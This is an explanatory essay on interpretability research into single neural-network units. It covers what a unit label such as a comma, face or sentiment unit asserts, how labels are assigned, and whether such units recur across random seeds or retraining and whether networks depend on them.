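# Why the meaning found in one network unit often does not carry over to other units, random seeds or retrained networks

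## What is a network unit, and what does it mean to say that it stands for a concept?

An artificial neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of thousands or millions of small, similar elements called neurons or units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the network does its task well. Nobody decides beforehand what any single unit should do, but researchers sometimes find a unit in a trained network whose output rises whenever the input contains a face, a favorable opinion or a comma. They then label it a face unit or a comma unit. Interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside, relies heavily on such labels.

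Each label comes from one unit of one network, examined on one collection of inputs, and may not hold elsewhere. Published findings on whether it does can look contradictory. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that short descriptions fit the units of a large language model well enough to predict when they will be active. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that few units of a language model have a counterpart in the same model trained again. Both findings can be right, but explaining why requires being precise about what a unit is and what it means to label one.

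### The arithmetic of one unit

A unit receives a list of numbers x, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve σ, the activation function:

activation = σ(w · x + b)

The result is a single number for each input. The unit's list of input weights, w, and its bias, b, determine which inputs make it active. Suppose that for an invented unit, number 412 in the fifth layer of a small language model, w · x is 3.2 on a word that follows a comma and 0.4 on most other words, and b is −2. The totals are then 1.2 and −1.6. A common activation function, GELU, multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, which gives activations of about 1.06 and −0.09. The unit is therefore active after commas and nearly inactive elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues show a similar real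 unit, in a replication of OpenAI's GPT-2, that is active almost exactly when the previous token (a word or piece of a word) contains a comma.

Units of this sort sit in a part of the network called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a vector of numbers for every token of the text and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it; researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP then works on each token by itself. Its output is

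MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Each row of the matrix W_in holds the input weights of one unit, and the matching column of W_out holds that unit's output weights. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 such units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP unit as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. So when the comma unit's activation is 1.06, it adds 1.06 times its output vector, which may shift what later layers compute and which word the model predicts. A label like "comma unit" normally describes only when the unit is active, not what it then does.

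Most recent language models, Llama and Gemma among them, use a more complicated unit. A gated unit has two lists of input weights, and its activation is a product:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smooth curve much like GELU. The product can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and it is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examine a unit in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose output weights promote the word "again". In about 17% of cases, both w_gate · x and w_in · x were negative, and the strongest of these activations came where "again" was a plausible next word. In about 68% of cases, only w_in · x was negative, and the next word tended to be an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". They found no obvious pattern when both were positive. The label "again" therefore describes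 only one of the unit's four sign combinations, and not the most common one.

### Other things that go by the name of neuron

Many published studies use "neuron" for something other than an MLP unit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), for example, describes convolution channels in the image classifier InceptionV1. A channel applies one small grid of weights at every position of an image, so it produces a map of activations. To get one number per image, a researcher has to take the map's maximum or average.

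An LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design for text, reads one symbol at a time. Each of its cells stores a number c and updates it at every step by the rule c_new = f · c_old + i · g. The network computes f, i and g from the current symbol and its own previous output. A cell's value can therefore depend on everything the network has read so far, which makes it well suited to tracking something like the mood of a passage.

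"Neuron" can also mean a coordinate of the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, uses the word most broadly, for the output of any single dimension of any component. By that count, each layer block of BERT base, a language model from Google, has 768 neurons and each of its attention heads has 64. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), uses the word much more narrowly, only for coordinates that the network's own operations single out, as an activation function does when it acts on each unit separately. Under this definition, an entry of the residual stream is not a neuron.

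The definition of "neuron" matters because a discouraging result about neurons in one sense may not apply to neurons in another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the multiplication by W_out, as their "neurons". When Arora and colleagues used the activations of the MLP units instead, the sets were about 100 times smaller.

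### Seeds, runs and further training

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. A number generator produces this randomness, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. A run is one complete training of an architecture from one seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) took five sizes of an existing family of language models and trained each nine more times, for a total of ten runs per size. The runs of a given size share their architecture, code, settings and body of text, and differ only in their starting weights and in the make-up of the batches. The software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences themselves differ between runs, as well as their order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing versions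 of one of these models that differ only in their starting weights with versions that differ only in data order. "Another seed" can therefore mean a larger or smaller change, depending on the study.

Retraining means training the same architecture again from scratch. Further training continues from a network's existing weights, and fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, usually to fit the network for some purpose. After fine-tuning, unit 412 of layer five is still recognizably the same unit because it developed from the same weights, so Shone and Dunlap can compare each unit of a fine-tuned model with the same unit of its base model. After retraining, the number 412 identifies only a position in the layer. The units of a layer could all swap places, taking their weights with them, without changing what the network computes, so there is no reason to expect the comma unit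 at its old number. Some studies look at both kinds of change. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), for example, compares five GPT-2 models trained from scratch and also follows their units from one saved stage of training to the next.

### What a label asserts

Sajjad and colleagues set out the study of units in terms of a model, a set of its units, a concept, and a dataset on which researchers record the activations. Put together, these give the full form of a label:

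*Unit u of network M responds to concept C, as judged on data D.*

In practice people tend to drop the last clause, and often the mention of M as well. "Responds to" is also loose. It may mean that the unit is active whenever C is present, only when C is present, or both. It also leaves open whether anything later in the network uses the activation. Saying that a unit *stands for* a concept usually suggests that something later does use it, and showing this takes a different kind of experiment.

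Even if C stays fixed, a label can fail to carry over in four ways. The data can change, the unit can change, the network can be replaced by one trained from scratch, or the network can be trained further. The comma unit can illustrate each.

Suppose researchers chose the label "comma" while reading news articles, where a comma mostly marks the edge of a clause. The unit might not activate on commas in computer code, where they separate the items of a list. It would have been responding to clause boundaries all along, which were hard to tell from commas in the news articles. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this dependence of explanations on the dataset among the reasons why the field moved away from single units.

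Unit 413 in the same network might be active on certain years, some German words and the occasional closing bracket, with no common thread that anyone can find. That would not make the label on unit 412 less accurate, but it would be a mistake to infer from unit 412 how the network generally works. Even near-duplicate units can differ. Gurnee and colleagues found groups of them that were active for the same string of letters, and in some groups the units responded differently from one another depending on whether the string was a whole word or part of a longer one.

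If the network is trained again with a new seed, unit 412 might be active in medical text instead. This is not yet a failure, because the numbering is arbitrary and another unit u′ of the new network M′, such as unit 2,903, might respond to commas. It is also possible that no unit does, because M′ represents commas in the joint activity of thirty units, each of which is also active for other reasons. In that case the label would fit no unit in M′, even if M′ handled punctuation just as well as the old network.

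Finally, a company fine-tunes the original network on code. The weights of unit 412 shift, and it is now active after semicolons too. Here the unit is easy to find, but its description is out of date.

Keeping M in the sentence also removes the apparent contradiction between the two bodies of work. Tigges and colleagues studied one network, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and their claim is about readability, meaning that for most units u of M there is a short description C that fits. Recurrence means that for a unit u of M there is a unit u′ of M′ that responds to the same things. Neither implies the other. Every unit in every run could be readable even if each run had different units. A unit might also recur across many runs even though nobody can describe what it responds to.

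### Universality and its levels

A label from one training run could safely be reused in another if networks reliably developed the same parts. The best-known proposal that they do is the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues presented it as the last of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of units, the simplest being a single unit. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

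Their evidence came from vision models. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse detail, in four different image classifiers. They had also seen some low-level features form again in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual set of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned against relying on correlation alone, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same photographs despite detecting different things. If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it to identify the parts of each new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few socially important models and study each one separately.

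Because a feature may be a combination of units, the hypothesis could hold while no single unit ever recurred. Gurnee and colleagues help here by separating four senses in which two networks can be alike. With the comma as the example:

1. *Functional*: the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. Both predict the same words after a comma.
2. *Algorithmic*: they get there by the same steps. Both first register the comma and then raise the probability of words like "and" and "but".
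3. *Representational*: they hold the same information. From the hidden state of either one, a researcher could work out whether the last token was a comma.
4. *Implementation*: individual components do the same job. Each network has a unit that is active after commas.

A unit's label carries over only with agreement at the fourth level. Agreement at the other three is possible even in a case like the thirty units above, where the network handles commas perfectly well but has no comma unit.

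Networks trained from different seeds do not always agree at the functional level either. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differ between runs. In the smallest models tested, two finished runs differed about as much as two untrained networks do, while larger models became more similar again late in training. Van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between runs in their answers to individual multiple-choice questions, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet when they trained simple classifiers to read parts of speech, sentiment and other properties off the hidden states, the results were similar across seeds. So the four levels do not form a strict order, and networks can be more alike in the information they contain than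 in their answers.

Gurnee and colleagues add that similarity at any of these levels is usually a matter of degree, and that a comparison must specify whether the networks differ in size, data, training objective, or only seed. They varied the seed because they considered it the smallest change available. The share of units that recur across seeds should therefore be a rough upper limit on the share that recur when the data or architecture changes as well.

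## How do researchers give a unit a meaning, and which cases made this convincing?

A unit outputs only numbers, so researchers give it a label such as "comma unit" by comparing those numbers with something people already have a word for. They can pick a unit and look for whatever it responds to, or pick a concept and search the network for the unit that follows it most closely. The second method always finds a best match, even if that match is poor, so it matters how researchers found the unit in each of the well-known cases.

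### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest way to give a unit a meaning is to record its activation on a large collection of inputs, look at the few dozen that activate it most, and name what they have in common.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, gave meanings to the units in whole layers of a convolutional network trained on 2.4 million photographs to distinguish 205 kinds of scene. To find the part of a picture that drove a unit, they covered a small patch at each of about 5,000 positions and noted where the activation changed. For each unit, they then showed crowd workers the 60 image regions with the strongest activations. The workers described a common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme as, for example, a color, texture, object part or object. To check that workers were paying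 attention, each set also included three images on which the unit's activation was strongly negative, which workers had to reject before they could submit. About 60% of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images.

In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, although the network's training labels named only scenes. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The workers rated every unit in the layer, so the result could not be explained by a few lucky finds. Zhou and colleagues also had a plausible explanation for why these objects had units. The number of units per object had a correlation of 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart, but only 0.54 with how common the object was.

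The method assumes that the examples that activate a unit most strongly represent the rest. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) disputes this, reporting that a unit's effect on the network's output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs. It therefore describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", and tries to predict weak activations as well as strong ones. Sajjad and colleagues add that reading examples by eye is subjective and does not scale to a whole network. But Tigges and colleagues found that the units of their language model have most of their effect when activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, the top examples are a fair guide in that model, at least for positive activations, though perhaps not in other models.

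### Synthesizing an input

Researchers can also construct the ideal input instead of looking for it in a collection. They start from an arbitrary image, work out how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeat. In symbols, they look for

x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1

where f(x) is the unit's activation on image x. The constraint fixes the overall size of the input, so that the procedure cannot raise the activation simply by turning up the contrast. What comes out is a picture, often a strange one, and a person still has to say what it shows. Text is harder, because there is no such thing as a slightly different word. Sajjad and colleagues describe a workaround, but it often produces nonsense.

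The most famous use of this method was on the face unit of Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. Their network had a billion connections and learned, without labels, to reconstruct single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. To find a face unit, they ran 37,000 test images, 13,026 of them faces, through the network and measured how well each unit separated faces from everything else, trying 20 activation thresholds per unit. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Its synthesized input looked like a face, and so did the 48 test images that activated it most.

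The unit's 81.7% accuracy compares with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time and 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters, each a patch cut from the training images. The unit still got nearly 6,800 of the test images wrong. Le and colleagues chose both the unit and its threshold on the same images that they used to report its accuracy, which inflates the result. The inflation was probably small, since the best unit of the same network before training reached only 67.0%. They used the same procedure to find a unit for cat faces, with about 75% accuracy, and one for human bodies, with about 77%. These were weak detectors by any practical standard, but they impressed people because the network had learned them without labels.

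Ten years later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) presented more striking examples from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across its "Spider-Man" unit while looking through the images that activated each unit most. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the unit responds to images of the character in costume, drawings of him, spiders, and the written word "spider". A photograph and a written word share no shape or texture, so the unit was hard to dismiss as a detector of some simple visual pattern.

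Goh and colleagues studied a CLIP unit that responds to Donald Trump by hand-sorting about 650 images from across its range of activation, not just the top examples. Among images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% had to do with Trump. Photographs of close associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly, and rainbow flags pushed it below zero. The researchers also checked a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, which has thousands, and judged 76% of them interpretable, plus or minus 12 points. But they could not find a unit for some things CLIP can recognize. For example, the model could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers searched for a San Francisco unit without success.

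### Scoring units against labeled images

Both methods so far depend on a person's visual judgment. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced that judgment with a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, covering colors, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The researchers assembled a collection of images, called Broden, in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each concept. For each convolution channel, their procedure returns the best-fitting concept and a score.

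1. Record the channel's activation map for every image, and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of all activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the pixels where the activation is at least T. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
3. For every concept, compare M with the pixels L that people marked as that concept. The score is the intersection over union, summed over the images:

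IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

4. Take the concept with the highest score. If the score exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

As an invented example, take three images and the concept "lamp". In the first image, the lamp covers 12 pixels, the mask covers 10, and they share 6, so the intersection is 6 and the union is 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. In the second, the lamp covers 8 pixels and the mask is empty, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 8. The third has no lamp, but the mask covers 6 pixels, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 6. The score is the total intersection divided by the total union, or (6 + 0 + 0) / (16 + 8 + 6) = 6/30 = 0.20. A missed lamp and a false alarm both lower the score because they add to the union but not to the intersection.

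A threshold of 0.04 is low by this measure. If the mask and the lamps each covered 100 pixels in all, an overlap of 8 pixels would be enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. The unit would count as a lamp detector even though 92% of its mask lay on other things. But the threshold is hard to reach for large concepts. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can score at most about 0.025 against a concept that covers 20% of them, even if the mask lies entirely within the concept, so a perfectly reliable sky unit might fail. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which was what they mainly wanted to compare.

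The researchers also compared the automatic labels with human judgment. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted a human-written label for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters found the automatic label descriptive 71% of the time, against 91% for the human labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had too few words for simple patterns. Some disagreements were about what the unit detects. For example, people labeled one unit "windows", while the automatic method labeled it "chequered". A fixed dictionary makes scores comparable between networks, but a unit whose concept is missing from it will get either no label or the nearest wrong one.

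Earlier work had reported that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves, which would make labeling single units arbitrary. Bau and colleagues tested this in their most important experiment. They multiplied the 256 activations of that same AlexNet layer by a random rotation, which turns each unit into a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and compute exactly what it did before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Interpretability in this layer therefore depended on examining the units themselves rather than arbitrary mixtures of them.

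### Units that follow a text

In a text model, researchers can give a unit a meaning by watching its value as the network reads. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel source code, and colored each character by the value of a single cell. One cell started high at the beginning of a line and fell with every character until the line ended. Since the lines were about 70 characters long, this cell would help predict the next line break. Another cell switched on at an opening quotation mark and off at the closing one. Other cells tracked code comments or the depth of indentation.

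The quotation cell was more persuasive because it kept track of one quotation for about 230 characters, even though training could adjust the weights only for dependencies up to 100 characters long. Karpathy and colleagues supposed that the cell had developed on short quotations and then worked on longer ones too, as one would expect if it stored whether a quotation was open.

They picked these cells by eye from the best network for each text. In a blog post that year, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interesting and interpretable role, and wrote that many of the rest did nothing interpretable.

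When the concept is a grammatical one, researchers can let statistics do the searching. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, start with sentences in which every word has a tag, such as "verb" or "determiner". They run a translation model or language model on the sentences and record the hidden state z for each word. They then train a linear classifier to predict the tag from z. It has one list of weights θ for each tag, and training minimizes

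−Σ log P(tag | z) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

Researchers associate a tag with the units that have the largest weights for it, positive or negative. This ranks the units but does not describe any of them.

The list of units depends on the two penalties. A large λ₁ sets most weights to zero and leaves a few specialized units, while a large λ₂ spreads the weight over groups of units whose activations rise and fall together. The famous sentiment unit was found using a classifier with only the λ₁ penalty. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties, at settings that reduced the classifier's accuracy only slightly. They found that a few units account for closed classes of words, such as "and" and "but", while information about verbs is spread over many units.

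A large weight is also weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier tagged English words correctly 93.5% of the time from the translation model's hidden states, but giving each word its most frequent tag scored 91.6%. Much of what the classifier picks up may therefore be the word's identity rather than its part of speech. Sajjad and colleagues also point out that a classifier can memorize the task instead of extracting what the network represents.

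### Descriptions written by a language model

None of these methods could produce a written description for every unit of a large model without enormous labor. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to GPT-4, which wrote descriptions for the MLP units of the older GPT-2 XL. In outline, the method had four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 that activate the unit most, a detail that Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* records.
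2. Show GPT-4 examples from these and have it write a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and have it guess the unit's activation on each token of some text. Bills and colleagues call this simulation.
4. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. This is the description's score.

According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), the score is based on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

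A description can get a high correlation score even if it misses part of what a unit responds to. Suppose the comma unit's activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, where the 8 is for a word after a comma and the 2 is for a word after a semicolon. From the description "words after a comma", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the description leaves out semicolons. The score mostly reflects whether the description gets the strongest activations right.

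According to OpenAI's summary of the work, GPT-4 described all 307,200 units, and over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the units with high-scoring descriptions were not very interesting. OpenAI also warns that the descriptions record a correlation and could do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Huang and colleagues soon found high error rates even among the best-scoring descriptions.

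Later systems build on this idea. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a unit's behavior into several meanings and revises their descriptions after checking them against the unit's activations. Tigges and colleagues have AI agents run experiments on a unit before describing it, then put the description through three tests that are much harder to pass than a correlation over ten excerpts. In the first, a judge model uses only the description to tell passages that activate the unit from random text, with 95% accuracy. In the second, replacing the unit's strong activations with simulated ones undoes 73% of the restorable damage caused by switching the unit off. In the third, a model can use the description to write new text that activates the unit more than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

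The choice of test matters because some scores hardly respond to errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) found that many commonly used scores stayed the same after massive changes to the concept labels. Most scores also don't measure a unit's effect on the model's output, and *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) notes that testing descriptions of that effect requires different methods.

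### Looking for the same unit in a second network

The classic cases showed that single units with recognizable meanings exist. Networks trained to name scenes, predict the next character in a text or match images with captions developed units that responded to lamps, quotations and Spider-Man, respectively, although they weren't trained to detect these things. Most of this evidence comes from observing activations, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the unit. It also gives little indication of whether another training run would have produced the same unit, even though several of the studies trained more than one network.

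Karpathy and colleagues trained dozens of networks, in three designs and several sizes, but compared only their predictions and did not look for the quotation cell in the others. Le and colleagues retrained their network without one of its processing steps, and the best face unit reached 78.5% accuracy. When they removed images with faces from the training data, the best unit reached only 72.5%. These figures cover only the most accurate unit in each network, and two units with similar accuracy could still respond to different kinds of face.

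Zhou and colleagues compared their scene network with a network of the same architecture trained to name objects in ImageNet. The ImageNet network's last convolutional layer had 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' legs and bodies. Architecture evidently does not by itself determine which units develop, but the networks differed in both task and training images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the random seed.

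Bau and colleagues tested the effect of the starting weights alone by training AlexNet on scenes three more times from new random weights. All three runs had nearly the same accuracy and similar numbers of detectors and distinct concepts. That is reassuring about the method, but two layers can each have detectors for 60 concepts without all 60 being the same.

Goh and colleagues came closer to comparing the units themselves. They examined four CLIP models of different designs and sizes and found similar families of units in them, such as units for regions, emotions and art styles. But they describe which individual people get a unit as "stochastic", though well-represented and controversial figures are more likely to get one. Trump was the only person for whom they found a unit in every model.

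Only Dalvi and colleagues compared units across networks as part of their method. They trained three networks for each task, each on a different third of the data and from different starting weights, and ranked every unit by its highest correlation with any unit in the other two networks. Units that track a word's position in the sentence ranked near the top, and they also stood out in the classifier's ranking. But the ranking only orders units relative to each other, so it doesn't show how many of the lower-ranked units have a close counterpart in another network.

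## Does a network rely on the unit that tracks a concept?

To find out whether a network relies on a unit, researchers have to interfere with the unit and see what changes. The sentiment unit is a good first example because several teams have studied it. They have used it to classify reviews and to steer the text its network generates, tested how well a classifier does without it, and retrained the network from scratch.

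### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model, an LSTM variant with a single layer of 4,096 cells, was trained only to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly the next character. After a month of training, they ran the model over reviews with known ratings and recorded each cell's final value, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from these 4,096 values whether a review was favorable.

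OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that a classifier trained with a penalty favoring weights of zero used surprisingly few of the network's units, and that one of them corresponded to sentiment. On full-length IMDB movie reviews, the distribution of this unit's final values had two separate peaks, one for favorable reviews and one for unfavorable ones. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that the unit holds almost all the information the model retains about sentiment.

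The figures don't fully support that claim. They show that the other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment unit is known, but not how much information about sentiment those units contain on their own. An exact copy of the sentiment unit would add nothing to the classifier's accuracy, yet it could completely replace the original.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at a fixed value while the model wrote new reviews. At one extreme, the model wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the other it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. The negative samples sometimes contained favorable sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The experiment shows that the unit affects what the model writes, which the correlations could not show. But holding a unit at an extreme value shows only that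 later computation responds to it. The model might still write good complaints with the unit switched off, if other units carry the same information. The same caution applies to Shone and Dunlap's finding that, in newer models, the output vectors of single MLP units steer behavior about as well as trained methods do.

### The same model trained again

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained the model from scratch and fitted the same kind of classifier to its cells. One unit again had far more weight than the others, but its sign was reversed, so high values went with unfavorable reviews. NVIDIA had earlier reproduced the model and found the same reversal. Either sign is possible because flipping the unit's sign along with the signs of the weights around it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

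So retraining produced a sentiment unit again, but not the same one. The code that accompanies Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data* reads the sentiment unit at position 2,389. That position has no special meaning in a retrained network, and anyone who found the new unit but still treated high values as favorable would misclassify most reviews. The two units may also differ in other ways. Donnelly and Roegiest compared plots of the classifiers' weights, not the units' responses to the same reviews, so their result shows that a strong predictor of sentiment formed twice, but not that both predictors make the same mistakes or respond to the same phrases.

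They concluded that this kind of unit is a product of the architecture. The training data must matter too, because Denk (2018) trained similar models for a bachelor's project and reported that no sentiment unit developed from 0.2 million reviews.

### What a classifier loses without the unit

For their main experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest went back to the original weights that Radford and colleagues had released. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone, using four collections of reviews. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and MR consist of single sentences or short reviews about movies, CR of customer reviews, and IMDB of full-length movie reviews. The accuracies, in percent, were:

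| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. On SST, the classifier got about two more sentences right out of some 1,800. Donnelly and Roegiest read this as a sign that the unit can hinder the classifier, but changes of this size probably mean little, since they also found that deleting a different unit, one barely better than chance by itself, raised accuracy to 92.15%. More importantly, the other 4,095 units contain enough information about sentiment for the classifier to work without the sentiment unit.

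Information about sentiment was also spread across many units. Donnelly and Roegiest drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit, whose score of 88.52% fell in the lower tail of theirs. The comparison favors the random groups, since a classifier with 100 inputs can combine many weak signals while a threshold on one unit cannot. The sentiment unit is still remarkable for nearly matching groups of 100 units, although a few other single units came close to it. However, the experiment rules out the possibility that nearly all of the information about sentiment is in one unit.

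Donnelly and Roegiest also tested whether it matters when the units' values are read. Radford and colleagues had described the sentiment unit as a running estimate of the *local* sentiment of a review, and their classifier used only the values after the last character. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier using all 4,096 final values fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about what it would score by labeling every sentence positive. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, one extra word hardly changed accuracy, but ten extra positive words reduced it to 50.30%. A classifier trained on each unit's average over the whole text still scored 89.13% on SST with "Wonderful" added. These figures are for the full set of units, so the weakness is not limited to the sentiment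 unit. They show that the final values mostly reflect the most recent text, and that a classifier can score over 90% on ordinary reviews without measuring the opinion of the review as a whole.

These deletions changed only the classifier's input, not the language model. The sentiment unit still worked as usual while the model processed a review, and it could pass its information to other units at every step, so the new classifier could get that information from them. Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the classifier after each deletion, which let it adjust. Their experiment therefore measures whether sentiment can be recovered from the other units, not whether the language model would predict text less well or write different reviews if the sentiment unit were held at zero throughout.

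### Switching units off inside the network

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did switch units off inside the network, though in image classifiers and not in a language model. They wanted to know whether units with a clear preference for one class of image matter more than units without one. For each unit, they found the class with the highest average activation, μ_max, and the average over all other classes, μ_rest, and computed

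selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 6 on pictures of cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit active only for cats scores 1, and a unit with the same average for every class scores 0. The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero, without changing any weights, and measured how much the network's error on new images increased. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole channel.

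Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective units might even harm a network, and that methods based on finding a unit's ideal input could mislead. They added that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as fur or wheels, so the result might not extend to the units that interpretability researchers usually label.

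Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing a unit hardly changes a network's overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. One channel in their AlexNet, trained to recognize 365 kinds of place, responded to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so even severe damage to a few classes barely changes overall accuracy. For more than half of the channels in the same layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

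Some of these drops must be due to chance, because the largest of 365 changes will look large even when the unit has no special role. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, as in the earlier Network Dissection experiment, and removed one of the resulting mixtures instead of a unit. The drop for the worst-hit class was then smaller, so the network depended more on its actual units than on arbitrary mixtures of them. Removing a more selective unit also tended to cause a larger drop for the worst-hit class, but *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 and notes that many highly selective units were unimportant.

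The two papers are compatible, because a bed unit matters for recognizing bedrooms, but so do several other units. When Zhou and colleagues removed a class's most important units one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Such sharing makes it hard to interpret the effect of removing a single unit. If two units do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blame reliance on this method for some of the conflicting results in the literature, including a study in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity is useful. They instead changed the training objective to penalize selective units and examined the resulting networks. *Towards falsifiable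 interpretability research* (2020) summarizes the experiment as showing that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and sometimes perform better without it. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' point, because a trained network may depend on its bed unit even though the same architecture could have learned the task without one.

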